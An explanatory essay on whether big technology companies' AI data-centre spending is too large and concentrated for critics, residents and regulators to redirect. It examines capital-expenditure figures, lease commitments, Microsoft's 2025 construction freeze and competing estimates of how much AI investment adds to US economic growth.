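# Is AI investment too large and concentrated for outside critics to redirect?

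## What does it mean to call AI investment too large to redirect?

A few American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), enough to show up in US growth figures. Some people conclude that nobody outside those companies can change the course of AI any more, because a government that tried would risk a recession. Others expect the data centres to provoke a public revolt. The disagreement is partly about economics and partly about what politicians fear. It is also confused, because people use "changing the course of AI" to mean several different things.

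### What the money buys

A data centre is a warehouse-like building full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. AI data centres rely on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and use far more electricity than conventional ones. In *AI First*, a report from a left-leaning climate policy group, Yau, Haugen and colleagues put a conventional data centre at 5 to 10 megawatts and a large AI one at 100 megawatts or more, about as much as 80,000 households use. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is a 5-gigawatt project, roughly as much as five large nuclear reactors produce, and Meta is paying for ten new gas-fired plants to power it.

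Developers need all this to train models and to run them. To train a model, they run enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjust its billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. This takes thousands of chips weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes much less computing each time, but it happens for every user request, and the bill grows as people give AI longer tasks. Yau and colleagues estimate that the chips last two to six years under heavy use, so developers have to keep spending on replacements after construction ends.

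The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies like these. Small firms have little chance of competing at the top. Zuckerman, in *AI’s railroad to corruption*, points out that a student could start Facebook in a dormitory, but training a leading model takes hundreds of millions, if not billions, of dollars in hardware and power.

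How much computing AI companies need depends on what they are trying to do. West (2026), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told the Senate banking committee that building very large models, and borrowing to pay for them, was a strategic choice. West helps to lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She blamed a concentrated market and a perceived race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people at most mental work. If that is right, demand for data centres is open to pressure in a way it would not be if the technology required them.

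### The critics and what they want

Outside critics here are people and organizations that try to change AI development without owning or running AI companies. They include campaign groups, residents, voters, litigants, legislators and regulators, who agree on little.

Residents mostly object to a particular site. In the Westwood neighbourhood of Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI has run its Colossus data centres on dozens of methane gas turbines since 2024. LeFlore (2026) writes in *Who Pays for AI's Buildout?* that most of the turbines had no air-quality permits for about a year. xAI called them temporary and mounted them on wheels. In a national Pew survey from September 2026, the environment was a leading worry about data centres, followed by home energy costs and the quality of life nearby. People with these complaints may have no opinion on what AI models should be able to do.

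Yau and colleagues would go much further: they would slow and shrink the buildout, decommission some private data centres, build publicly owned computing in their place and ban the most harmful uses of AI. Reformers from competition policy and finance worry about who will pay if the boom ends badly. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) asks Congress to refuse a bailout, set up a new regulator and turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud. He would also separate making models from owning data centres, as the Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from dealing in securities.

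AI safety advocates fear that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. They care about which models companies train and release, so quieter data centres with fair electricity contracts would not reassure them. Other critics find them hard to work with. Hauser (2026), in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, argued that people who really believe in such risks should accept policies somewhat short of their ideal.

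An official who restricts data centres, such as a governor, is both an outside critic and one of the people the other critics are trying to persuade.

### Five ways to redirect AI

To redirect AI is to change its course in one of five ways.

- Stop it: a project or practice ends for good. By the count of Yau and colleagues, local opposition helped to block or stall 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025, and the blocked ones belong here.
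- Slow it: the same thing happens, but later. In 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed a one-year moratorium, or temporary halt, on new hyperscale data centres, as Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout*, recounts.
- Move it: a company builds somewhere else. The finance professor Jeremy Siegel, whom Pringle (2026), in *Hyperscalers have got a huge PR problem with data centers*, quotes, expects this as a matter of course, since another community will want the jobs and taxes.
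- Attach conditions: the project goes ahead on different terms. In August 2026 Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania signed an order with new requirements for data-centre developers on energy costs, transparency and environmental protection.
- Change which models companies train and release. A legislature might forbid a dangerous kind of experiment, or make developers liable for harm so that they hold a risky model back. MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, sees policymakers moving towards safety rules and wants Congress to hold hearings on liability.

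These outcomes are easy to confuse while events are still unfolding. A stalled project may die or may open two years late, so a total that combines "blocked" and "stalled" projects doesn't show how many will never be built. Moving a project to the next county fully satisfies neighbours who opposed it but changes nothing for someone worried about AI itself. Conditions also vary widely in strength. In March 2026 large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to pay the full cost of the power infrastructure they need, but Sofi notes that no single institution has authority over both the wholesale and the retail side of those costs.

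The two kinds of redirection that differ most are changing how much gets built and changing what gets trained and released. A town can block a data centre without altering any model, and a legislature could forbid the release of some class of models while data centre construction continues in Virginia. MacCarthy also treats the two separately. He expects a glut of data centres followed by a contraction that hurts the whole economy, but he still wants safety regulation and liability to go forward.

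### The argument and what would count against it

Laid out in steps, the argument that critics have already lost goes like this:

1. A few companies make most of the investment.
2. Economic growth in the United States depends on that investment.
3. Officials therefore avoid anything that might reduce it.
4. Critics cannot get what they want without officials, and what they want would reduce the investment.

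So the critics lose. People who find this persuasive usually leave the last premise unspoken. It looks like the weakest of the four.

The claim that AI investment is concentrated has strong initial support. According to Ramzanali, the five hyperscalers plan about $700 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) in 2026. The claim would be weaker if the money came from many medium-sized investors with different interests, none of them large enough to alarm a government by pausing investment. Even if the claim holds, concentration helps critics in one way, because five companies are much easier to sue or regulate than thousands.

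The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* accepts that AI spending provides much of the current growth but treats the share spent on imports as an important open question. Money spent on a chip made abroad adds nothing directly to American output, so a large import share would weaken the claim that growth depends on AI spending. Signs that other investment would replace AI spending would also weaken it. West told senators that AI may be drawing capital away from the rest of the economy. If so, some of that capital would presumably return if AI spending fell.

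The claim about officials is the hardest to test. Political scientists call the mechanism structural power: a business has influence because officials fear it will invest less, whether or not it lobbies. Restrictions from governments that could lose a lot of investment would be evidence against the claim, and Shapiro seems to be an example. In 2025 he boasted that Amazon's $20 billion plan was the largest private investment in Pennsylvania's history, and a year later he signed his order. But he was facing an election, and his conditions may not reduce investment in the state.

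Officials may also leave the industry alone for strategic reasons rather than out of fear of losing growth. Yau and colleagues describe a feeling in Washington that AI is "too strategic to fail", and in April 2026 President Donald Trump formally declared grid infrastructure essential to national defence. Fear of lost growth would be a more convincing explanation if officials backed down when companies threatened to build less, but not otherwise.

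Two kinds of evidence would count against the claim that critics need officials and threaten investment. First, critics might succeed through the courts or the companies' own financiers instead. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor who spoke to Pringle, wants large investors to set conditions before they invest. Second, capital spending might continue after a government passes a rule about models. In that case, fear of recession would never have been a reason to oppose the rule, although companies could still persuade officials beforehand that it was.

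### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of this claim comes from the industry's side. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, posted that AI investment made up half of economic growth. "A reversal would risk recession," he wrote. "We can’t afford to go backwards." The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* reproduces the post as an early sign of a campaign for public rescue. The timing encouraged that reading, because earlier that month OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had floated a federal "backstop", a government promise to cover losses or guarantee debts if an investment fails, and then withdrawn the idea. Marcus, in *A tale of two AI capitalisms*, thought Sacks was preparing the ground for a bailout. According to Asianet Newsable, Sacks replied the next day that he opposed a bailout and saw no need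 for one.

By May 2026 Sacks had left the White House and was going further. In a post that Bove (2026) examined in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, Sacks wrote, "Stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy." He added, "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is." This comes close to claiming that officials will side with the investment whatever voters think of the technology.

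The subject changed between the two posts, from a fall in investment to a halt in "progress". The growth statistics are relevant to the first. They count spending on equipment and software, so they cannot show what would happen if companies kept building but had to train or release different models. Sacks was also arguing that critics ought to lose, which is a separate question from whether they will. In January, according to Fortune (2026), he also worried that 1,200 different state laws could make the country lose the AI race, an argument that doesn't depend on any view about recessions.

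Writers with no stake in the boom have described the same dependence with more unease. In autumn 2025, Matteo Wong and Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic (*Here's How the AI Crash Happens*) that America seemed to be in "a sort of benevolent hostage situation", with AI spending adding more to growth than all consumer spending did. They were writing about what would happen to everyone else if the boom failed. They did not claim that legislators had lost the power to act, though the word "hostage" could easily lead readers to that conclusion.

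Many of the industry's opponents draw that conclusion, or at least fear it is true. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, recalls that the failure of the leading developers was beginning to feel unthinkable even before Friar spoke, and warns that they keep entrenching themselves in the economy. Zuckerman expects a repeat of the railway age, when concentrated wealth bought political power. West told the Senate that a bailout was arguably already under way, citing federal land for data centres and a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear reactor that will power Microsoft's data centres.

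"Too big to fail" and "too large to redirect" are different claims. "Too big to fail" is about whether the government would rescue the companies in a collapse, and the government can attach conditions to a rescue. Ramzanali opposes a rescue, but says that any relief should at least bring public benefits, such as a government shareholding. He wants reforms ready in advance because Congress will be in a hurry. On his account, a crash could be the critics' best chance to redirect AI investment.

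*The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that dependence means helplessness. It describes a government that reduces the risk of building data centres, finds foreign buyers for American AI and takes shares in key suppliers. This support goes well beyond avoiding harm to the industry, which makes the critics' position look worse in the short run. But an industry that relies so heavily on the state gives the state considerable bargaining power, and Chen advises critics to redirect that power instead of asking government to withdraw.

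Another argument for giving up on redirecting AI investment is that if one company does not build AGI, another will. This argument does not depend on economics, so better growth figures would not settle it. The AI Now Institute's *AI’s False Gods* (2025) criticizes such talk of AGI for lending AI a "veneer of inevitability".

### The case that size helps the critics

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, accept that the boom is "dangerously intertwined" with the economy but draw the opposite conclusion. They describe a chain of five steps. First, voters turn against data centres over electricity bills, water use, ugly buildings and fear for their jobs. Democrats then compete to restrict or block projects. Republicans back away from the industry after seeing their own candidates punished. Fewer new data centres open, so AI companies run short of computing power. Finally, investors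 begin to doubt share prices that assume relentless growth.

On this view, the scale of the spending makes the companies vulnerable, because a physical site is easier to picket than software. A campus the size of Hyperion needs land, water, power lines and permits, and somebody could refuse each of those. The companies have also committed to years of future purchases and leases, which makes delay expensive.

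By August 2026 there were examples of the early steps. Shapiro's Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, was campaigning to halt data-centre development, and in Wisconsin a Republican ally of Trump was running advertisements attacking a Democrat for welcoming it. Meta had announced a $1 billion fund for teachers and emergency services in communities with its data centres, which suggests it thought local opinion could hurt it. The later steps were forecasts, and VandeHei and Allen relied partly on private conversations with Republicans and AI executives, who have their own reasons to sound alarmed. Pringle reported in November that shares had fallen on the prospect of closer scrutiny after the Democrats' landslide in the midterm elections. One week's fall in share prices is only weak evidence for the last step, but it does support it.

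The two sides agree about the size of the spending and mostly agree about the economy's dependence on it. They differ over whether politicians fear losing investment more than losing votes. Even if all five steps happened, the revolt would be about how much gets built. A company short of computing power might train fewer models or use what it has for the most profitable ones, and voters angry about their electricity bills would have no particular say in that choice.

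## How much is being spent, by whom and in how many places?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect their combined capital expenditure for 2026 to be between $720 billion and $740 billion. That already exceeds Ramzanali's figure of about $700 billion, which also covered Oracle. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' results each quarter, and most of the figures in this table come from it. The figures are in billions of dollars.

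| Company | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October | Share of October total | Spent July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 30% | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 27% | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (an estimate) | 170 | 23% | 45.2 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 19% | 34.9 |
| All four | 640 or more | 720–740 | 100% | 210.2 |

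The shares use the midpoint of each range, and rounding leaves them a point short of 100.

All four companies now plan to spend more than they planned in January. Alphabet made its largest increase in July, raising its plan from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, when analysts had expected about $188 billion (S&P Global, 2026). Only Microsoft has lowered its figure since then, by $5 billion, because other firms were late in delivering data-centre capacity that it still wants. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). By the end of September the four had spent more than $515 billion, about 70% of the year's plan, so the 2026 total is unlikely to change much.

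Fitzgerald notes that the four companies spent 84% as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. Alphabet spent $52.5 billion of that, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025), so its budget has nearly quadrupled in two years.

Spending in 2025 totaled roughly $400 billion. Amazon spent $128 billion, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). In October 2025, Alphabet forecast $91–93 billion for the year and Meta $70–72 billion, according to KPRC's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025). Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its annual accounts don't cover the same period as the others', but its spending has grown the most slowly of the four. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's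 spending was 30% higher than a year earlier, while Amazon's and Alphabet's had more than doubled.

### What the companies have said about 2027

The companies have not yet given figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" that year and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites Melissa Otto of S&P Global, who reports expected tech infrastructure spending of $1.2 trillion in 2027, up from $790 billion in 2026 and $404 billion in 2025. Her 2026 figure is higher than the four companies' own guidance, so she is probably counting more firms.

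These are forecasts of what companies will choose to do, and there is some reason to doubt them. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell to $62 billion over the twelve months to September from $209 billion a year before, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's shares lost almost 13% the day after its October results, its worst trading day ever, although weak growth in its search business was a large part of the reason. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors, "We can fund this plan." He may well be right, but the companies are now financing the buildout with much less cash to spare, and several will need to borrow.

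### How large is this next to the economy, and how much of it is AI?

US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, is around $32 trillion. On that basis, the four companies' spending equals roughly 2.3% of GDP in 2026, up from a little under 1% in 2024.

That percentage overstates what they spend in the United States, because the guidance covers spending worldwide. Microsoft, for example, has bought land and started projects in many countries. If, for illustration, a fifth of the money went abroad, the American part would be about 1.8% of GDP. Neither percentage measures how much AI adds to economic growth.

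Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio notes, and Amazon also runs a very large delivery business. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, or 65%. If only the AWS share of Amazon's budget is for AI, but everything the other three companies spend is, the AI total for 2026 is about $650 billion, or nine-tenths of the four companies' combined spending. The true share is probably lower, since AWS and the other companies also buy ordinary servers and office buildings. None of them publishes the figures needed to calculate it.

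Amazon's purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion over the twelve months to September. Amazon attributed the increase primarily to AI, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Alphabet also says the vast majority of its spending goes to infrastructure that supports AI.

Some of the rise also comes from higher prices. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relays Hood's explanation that about three-quarters of Microsoft's latest quarterly spending went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, and that this included higher costs for memory and storage. Hood gave no dollar amount for the higher costs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase bought more computing power and how much only covered higher prices. Capital expenditure can therefore overstate how fast AI is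 growing, because a company could spend 20% more and install hardly any more chips.

The mix of spending has also changed. A year earlier, short-lived equipment was only half of Microsoft's capital expenditure, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report by the Chinese newswire 财联社. Given the quarterly totals, this means that spending on short-lived equipment roughly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on buildings and other long-lived assets fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion. The late deliveries from other firms probably explain part of the fall.

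### A few companies, several hundred sites

Four boards of directors approve nearly all of the spending in the table, but the data centres are spread over many sites. The common description "a few buildouts" is therefore misleading about location. On 31 October 2026 Axios published a map of 720 planned or active data-centre sites in the United States. Microsoft alone added 24 data centres between July and September.

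Some planned sites will never open, and they vary enormously in size. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) focus on the largest. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction building by building and sells the data. They count more than 24 gigawatts (GW) of capacity on 40 campuses, all due in 2027, an average of about 600 megawatts per campus. Several hundred smaller or less advanced sites are also well into construction, and SemiAnalysis expects the world to add more than 50 GW that year.

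If Ontiveros and colleagues are right, 40 campuses will supply nearly half of the new capacity. That is some concentration by place as well, though 40 is still a lot of places, with different utilities, local governments and courts. The forecast is disputed. Brad Gerstner, an investor at Altimeter, guessed that the industry would manage only about 25 GW in 2027. Ontiveros and colleagues reply that his figure was a hunch and that their 40 campuses alone come close to it. They sell forecasts to people betting on the boom, but they have also reported many delays, including one at an Oracle site in New Mexico.

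The number of sites matters because a company that fails to get permission in one county can often build in another. Training a model doesn't require a data centre near the users, so the company can look in many states or in other countries. If residents blocked a 600-megawatt campus and the company never replaced it, the loss would be a little over 1% of the capacity that Ontiveros and colleagues expect to be added in 2027. To reduce that year's additions by a tenth, opponents would have to block eight campuses of that size and prevent the companies from building replacements.

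Moving to another site still takes time, and the delay does more harm when every company is short of capacity. Microsoft presumably wanted to replace its late buildings with others but could not do so within the quarter. Alphabet has been renting computing power from other companies at higher prices because it cannot build its own quickly enough. A refusal in one county can therefore delay a company for a year or more, even if it eventually builds elsewhere. These examples do not show how often local opposition has caused such delays.

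Ownership of data centres is more spread out than the spending figures suggest, because the company that uses one may be renting it. Ontiveros and colleagues give the examples of a site in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe built, and a very large one in Georgia, which they attribute jointly to Microsoft and the developer QTS. Meta holds only a 20% stake in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that it expects to cost $41 billion. Other investors are to put up the remaining 80%, about $33 billion, and Meta will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald isn't sure whether even Meta's own 20% will appear in its reported capital expenditure. The totals in the table therefore leave out some of the construction done for these companies. These arrangements also mean that critics can sometimes put pressure on a landlord or a lender as well as on the company using the data centre.

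### Which commitments can the companies still drop?

An announced $10 billion campus may be a half-finished building or a field that somebody has an option to buy, and the difference matters to anyone hoping to redirect the investment.

Campuses already under construction are the hardest to stop. Most of the 40 due in 2027 are more than half finished, with outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place. Much of the money already spent on them is a sunk cost, which the owner cannot recover by leaving. Suppose a campus costs $10 billion and the company has spent $6 billion. The company will finish it if it expects the campus to bring in more than the remaining $4 billion, even if it regrets having started. To stop a project at this stage, opponents have to damage its prospects far more than they would have before construction began. But the company would rather pay for cleaner generators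 than abandon the campus, so officials can still obtain conditions like this if they have the legal power to impose them.

Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that companies signed just under $1 trillion of non-cancellable data-centre leases between January and mid-October 2026. A tenant owes the rent even if it has no use for the building, though it can sometimes sublet the space or negotiate a way out.

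Companies also sign long contracts for chips, servers and electricity. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $924.4 billion of purchase commitments in Alphabet's October regulatory filing. That is more than four times the company's capital expenditure for 2026, but the two are not directly comparable because the commitments run past 2031 and include items such as video rights. Alphabet also had $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet begun. It had given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, under which it may have to pay if a tenant does not.

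Ordering chips commits a company's money but not to a particular place, so if a county refuses a data centre, the company can install the same chips somewhere else. Chips also have short lives. About 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest on data centres, with expected lives of seven to 40 years. Even a company with a finished campus therefore has to decide every few years whether to fill it with new chips, so critics who fail to stop a building will have other chances to influence what happens inside it.

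Much of the rest is optional. A company can usually drop a plan for a site where it has not started work. It can also let an option on land expire or abandon a letter of intent, which is a non-binding outline of a deal with a landlord. Spending guidance for 2027 is optional too, except for the part that existing contracts cover.

None of these contracts obliges a company to release a particular model. But Alphabet has to pay its suppliers regardless, and a company with bills that large has a strong reason to fight any rule that might delay a profitable product.

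### Microsoft's retreat in 2025

Microsoft showed how much of this spending is optional when it chose to cut back. *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025), also from SemiAnalysis, estimates that Microsoft took more than 60% of all newly leased ready-to-use data-centre capacity from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024. By June 2024 it had leased more capacity in advance than the four other large hyperscalers put together, and it was talking to practically every data-centre landlord. Then it stopped signing new leases altogether.

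News reports in early 2025 said that Microsoft had cancelled 2 GW of leases. According to Patel and colleagues, the 2 GW consisted of non-binding letters of intent, and Microsoft walked away from considerably more than that over two quarters. It kept about 5 GW of binding leases on buildings due to start operating between 2025 and 2028. This is roughly what one would expect, since Microsoft could drop the letters of intent cheaply but would have had to pay for the binding leases anyway.

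Microsoft also froze about 1.5 GW of its own projects, which had been due to open in 2025 and 2026. Patel and colleagues thought this mattered more than the abandoned leases, which would make no difference until 2027 or later. Their research indicated that the frozen projects already had electricity and all the necessary approvals. Microsoft continued a little groundwork but stopped constructing the buildings, and it delayed or cancelled orders for cooling and electrical equipment. So a company can halt a project very late, even with every outside approval in place, if its own view of the project changes.

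No campaign group, court or regulator appears in this account. Patel and colleagues describe the freeze together with a shift by OpenAI, then closely tied to Microsoft, and faster building by Oracle and by Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. If OpenAI's demand went to other suppliers, the freeze affected who built data centres more than how many were built. The four companies' combined spending still rose through 2025.

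The episode is good evidence that a giant company's spending plans can be cut. One head-office decision delayed several large campuses at once, while local opponents would have had to win several separate fights to do the same. The episode is weaker evidence that outsiders could bring about such a decision, and the retreat did not last. By October 2026 Microsoft was planning to spend about $170 billion in the calendar year and was waiting for other firms to finish buildings it wanted to use.

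## How much does economic growth depend on AI spending?

AI spending adds to American growth, but much less than the most widely quoted figures suggest. Economists' estimates range from 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 to "basically zero" for the whole year. Most of these economists started from the same government statistics. They disagree mainly about how to treat imported chips and which spending to count as AI.

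### How investment enters GDP

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the government agency that compiles the figures, calculates GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

New data centres, the servers inside them and the software that companies buy all count as investment. Investment includes foreign goods, but GDP covers only what the United States produces, so the Bureau of Economic Analysis subtracts imports. If a company buys a $30,000 chip from a factory in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $30,000 and GDP stays the same. The import is subtracted because the chip was made abroad, not because buying it did any harm. If the company then pays an American electrician $1,000 to install the chip, GDP rises by $1,000.

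Growth is the change in GDP from one period to the next. What investment adds to growth therefore depends on how much investment has changed:

contribution to growth ≈ (investment this year − investment last year) ÷ last year's GDP

An industry's spending adds to economic growth only when it rises. If the industry spends $700 billion every year, it adds nothing to growth after the first year, even though it still employs just as many people. Statisticians also strip out price rises, so paying more for the same memory chips does not count as growth.

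### A worked example

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $400 billion in 2025 and plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, the midpoint of their guidance. With GDP simplified to $32 trillion throughout, the $330 billion increase adds about 1.0 percentage point to growth (330 ÷ 32,000).

That would be correct only if the companies spent all the money in the United States on American goods. Alphabet and Microsoft spend most of it on servers and similar equipment, which mostly comes from abroad. If imports make up 60% of the total, the remaining $132 billion adds about 0.4 points to growth. The contribution would be about 0.6 points with an import share of 40%, and 0.2 points with a share of 80%.

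The next year's contribution depends on what the companies do next. The table keeps the 60% import share.

| Combined spending in 2027 | Change from 2026 | Effect on growth, imports included | Effect on growth, imports removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | +$270 billion | +0.8 points | +0.3 points |
| $730 billion (flat) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $400 billion (back to 2025) | −$330 billion | −1.0 points | −0.4 points |

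Even if spending reaches the trillion dollars that Fitzgerald expects, it will add less to growth in 2027 than it did in 2026. If spending stays flat, the 0.4-point boost disappears, even without any cancellations. If spending returned to its 2025 level, it would subtract 0.4 points from growth instead of adding 0.4, so growth would be 0.8 points lower than in 2026.

The example still doesn't account for the companies' spending abroad. Analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend $794 billion worldwide in 2026, but Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts AI investment inside the United States, by companies of all kinds, at $581 billion, or 1.8% of GDP. The bank expects the share to reach 2.5% in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. On that path, AI investment would set a record in 2028 but add only about half as much to growth as in 2027, even if critics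 stopped opposing it.

### Why the published estimates differ

The most famous estimate is by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist. He calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but produced 92% of growth, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*. Take it away and the economy grew at an annual rate of just 0.1%. (An annual rate is the growth a full year would bring if every quarter matched this one.)

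Furman did not subtract imports, and his category was broad. Knightley points out in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* that information-processing equipment includes medical instruments and photocopiers.

A sector's share of growth is also unstable, because it depends on how fast the rest of the economy is growing. The chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, so a contribution of 0.4 points that quarter would have been 200% of growth. The same chart shows revised growth rates of 0.1% and 4% for the two quarters Furman studied. They average about 2%, which is higher than his numbers imply, so his 92% would probably be lower if recalculated today.

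Renaissance Macro Research, a forecasting firm, made a similar claim that summer. It calculated that AI spending had added more to growth in 2025 than all consumer spending (Fortune, 2025). That was possible because consumer spending, although about two-thirds of GDP, was growing slowly. By the third quarter of 2026, its growth had sped up to an annual rate of 4.2%, according to *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026), a Chinese report on the official figures. At two-thirds of GDP, consumer spending therefore added about 2.8 percentage points to growth. Business investment of every kind, which was roughly a seventh of GDP and growing by 16.1%, added a little over 2.

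Subtracting imports greatly lowers estimates of how much AI investment adds to growth. Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025 (reported by Gizmodo) because "most AI equipment is imported" (interview quoted in Futurism). Trade figures support his point about imports. Michael Waugh, a Federal Reserve economist, found that imports of AI-related products had risen 73% since 2023, while all other imports had risen only 3% (study described in Fortune (2026)).

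Official statistics may miss part of what AI companies produce. In September 2025, Goldman's analysts started from company revenues and removed price rises, imported inputs and foreign sales of equipment made abroad. They estimated that AI had added $160 billion to the economy since 2022, or about 0.3 points of growth a year, of which measured GDP captured only $45 billion, or 0.1 points a year (Fortune (2025)). Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* also disputes the claim that the contribution was zero, estimating that AI added 0.4 points to growth in 2025 as officially measured and 0.6 points after correcting for what the BEA misses.

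### The estimates for 2026

National accounts do not report AI spending separately, so economists have to estimate its contribution to growth from other categories. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by Soto, Thieu and Allen of the Federal Reserve Board, adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtracts net imports of computers and parts. Some of those imports are not investment, such as laptops for households, so the paper multiplies the import figure by capital goods' share of the combined total of capital and consumer goods.

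By this method, AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, or about a third, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Without subtracting 0.45 points for net computer imports, the contribution would have been about 1.2 points, more than half of growth.

Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, reaches a similar result for the second quarter by comparing it with the same quarter a year earlier. Under his broadest definition, which includes imports, technology investment accounts for 50% of growth. Computers and software alone account for 44%, or 36% after subtracting net imports of computers and chips. He settles on about a third because some of the spending has nothing to do with AI.

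These results are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both methods use the same raw data and count all software. American firms write much of that software, so subtracting imports does not remove it, and businesses would have bought some of it anyway. This probably explains part of the gap between these results and the forecast from Goldman, which in March 2026 still expected AI spending to have a minimal net effect on that year's GDP (Fortune, 2026).

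The BEA first reported third-quarter growth of 3.4% and then raised it to 4.3%. Its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists investment, consumer spending and government spending as the sources of growth. Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) notes that, by the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment was growing at an annual rate of 37.4%. But according to 牛, imports took 2.6 percentage points off growth, more than all business investment added. Not all of those imports were for AI, and some went to shops or warehouses.

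In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton discussed the first estimate and called AI's net contribution "more modest" than the investment figures suggest. He attributed most of the improvement over the previous quarter to inventories, or goods that companies had produced but not yet sold. If AI added 0.73 points, as it had in the first quarter, it would account for a sixth of growth instead of a third. It may well have added more, given how fast computer investment was rising.

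| Estimate | Period | Imports removed? | AI's contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | No | 92% of growth |
| Hatzius | 2025 | Yes | About zero |
| Morningstar | 2025 | Yes | 0.4 points, or 0.6 after correction |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 0.73 points, about a third of growth |
| Knightley, broadest measure | Year to second quarter of 2026 | No | 50% of growth |
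| Knightley, preferred measure | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Yes | 36% of growth |

Sacks's claim that AI made up half of growth is therefore defensible only if imports are not subtracted. A third is a reasonable estimate for the first half of 2026, which is still a large share for one kind of spending. The last quarter of 2025 suggests that growth does not simply follow AI spending. Technology spending kept expanding strongly, but a government shutdown cut public spending and growth almost stopped. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) adds that the high import share of the technology spending offset its effect on GDP.

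All these estimates measure what the economy gains from building AI and leave out what it may gain from using it. Soto and colleagues find that workers often complete some tasks faster with AI, but that these gains do not yet show up in economy-wide productivity. If they do, a rule that delays AI could reduce long-run prosperity, a loss that none of these figures include. That possibility would give officials no particular reason to fear a recession next year.

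### Share prices and consumer spending

AI also supports growth through the stock market. When shares rise, the people who own them feel richer and spend more, which economists call the wealth effect. This spending depends on what investors expect AI companies to earn, so it could fall sharply even while construction continues.

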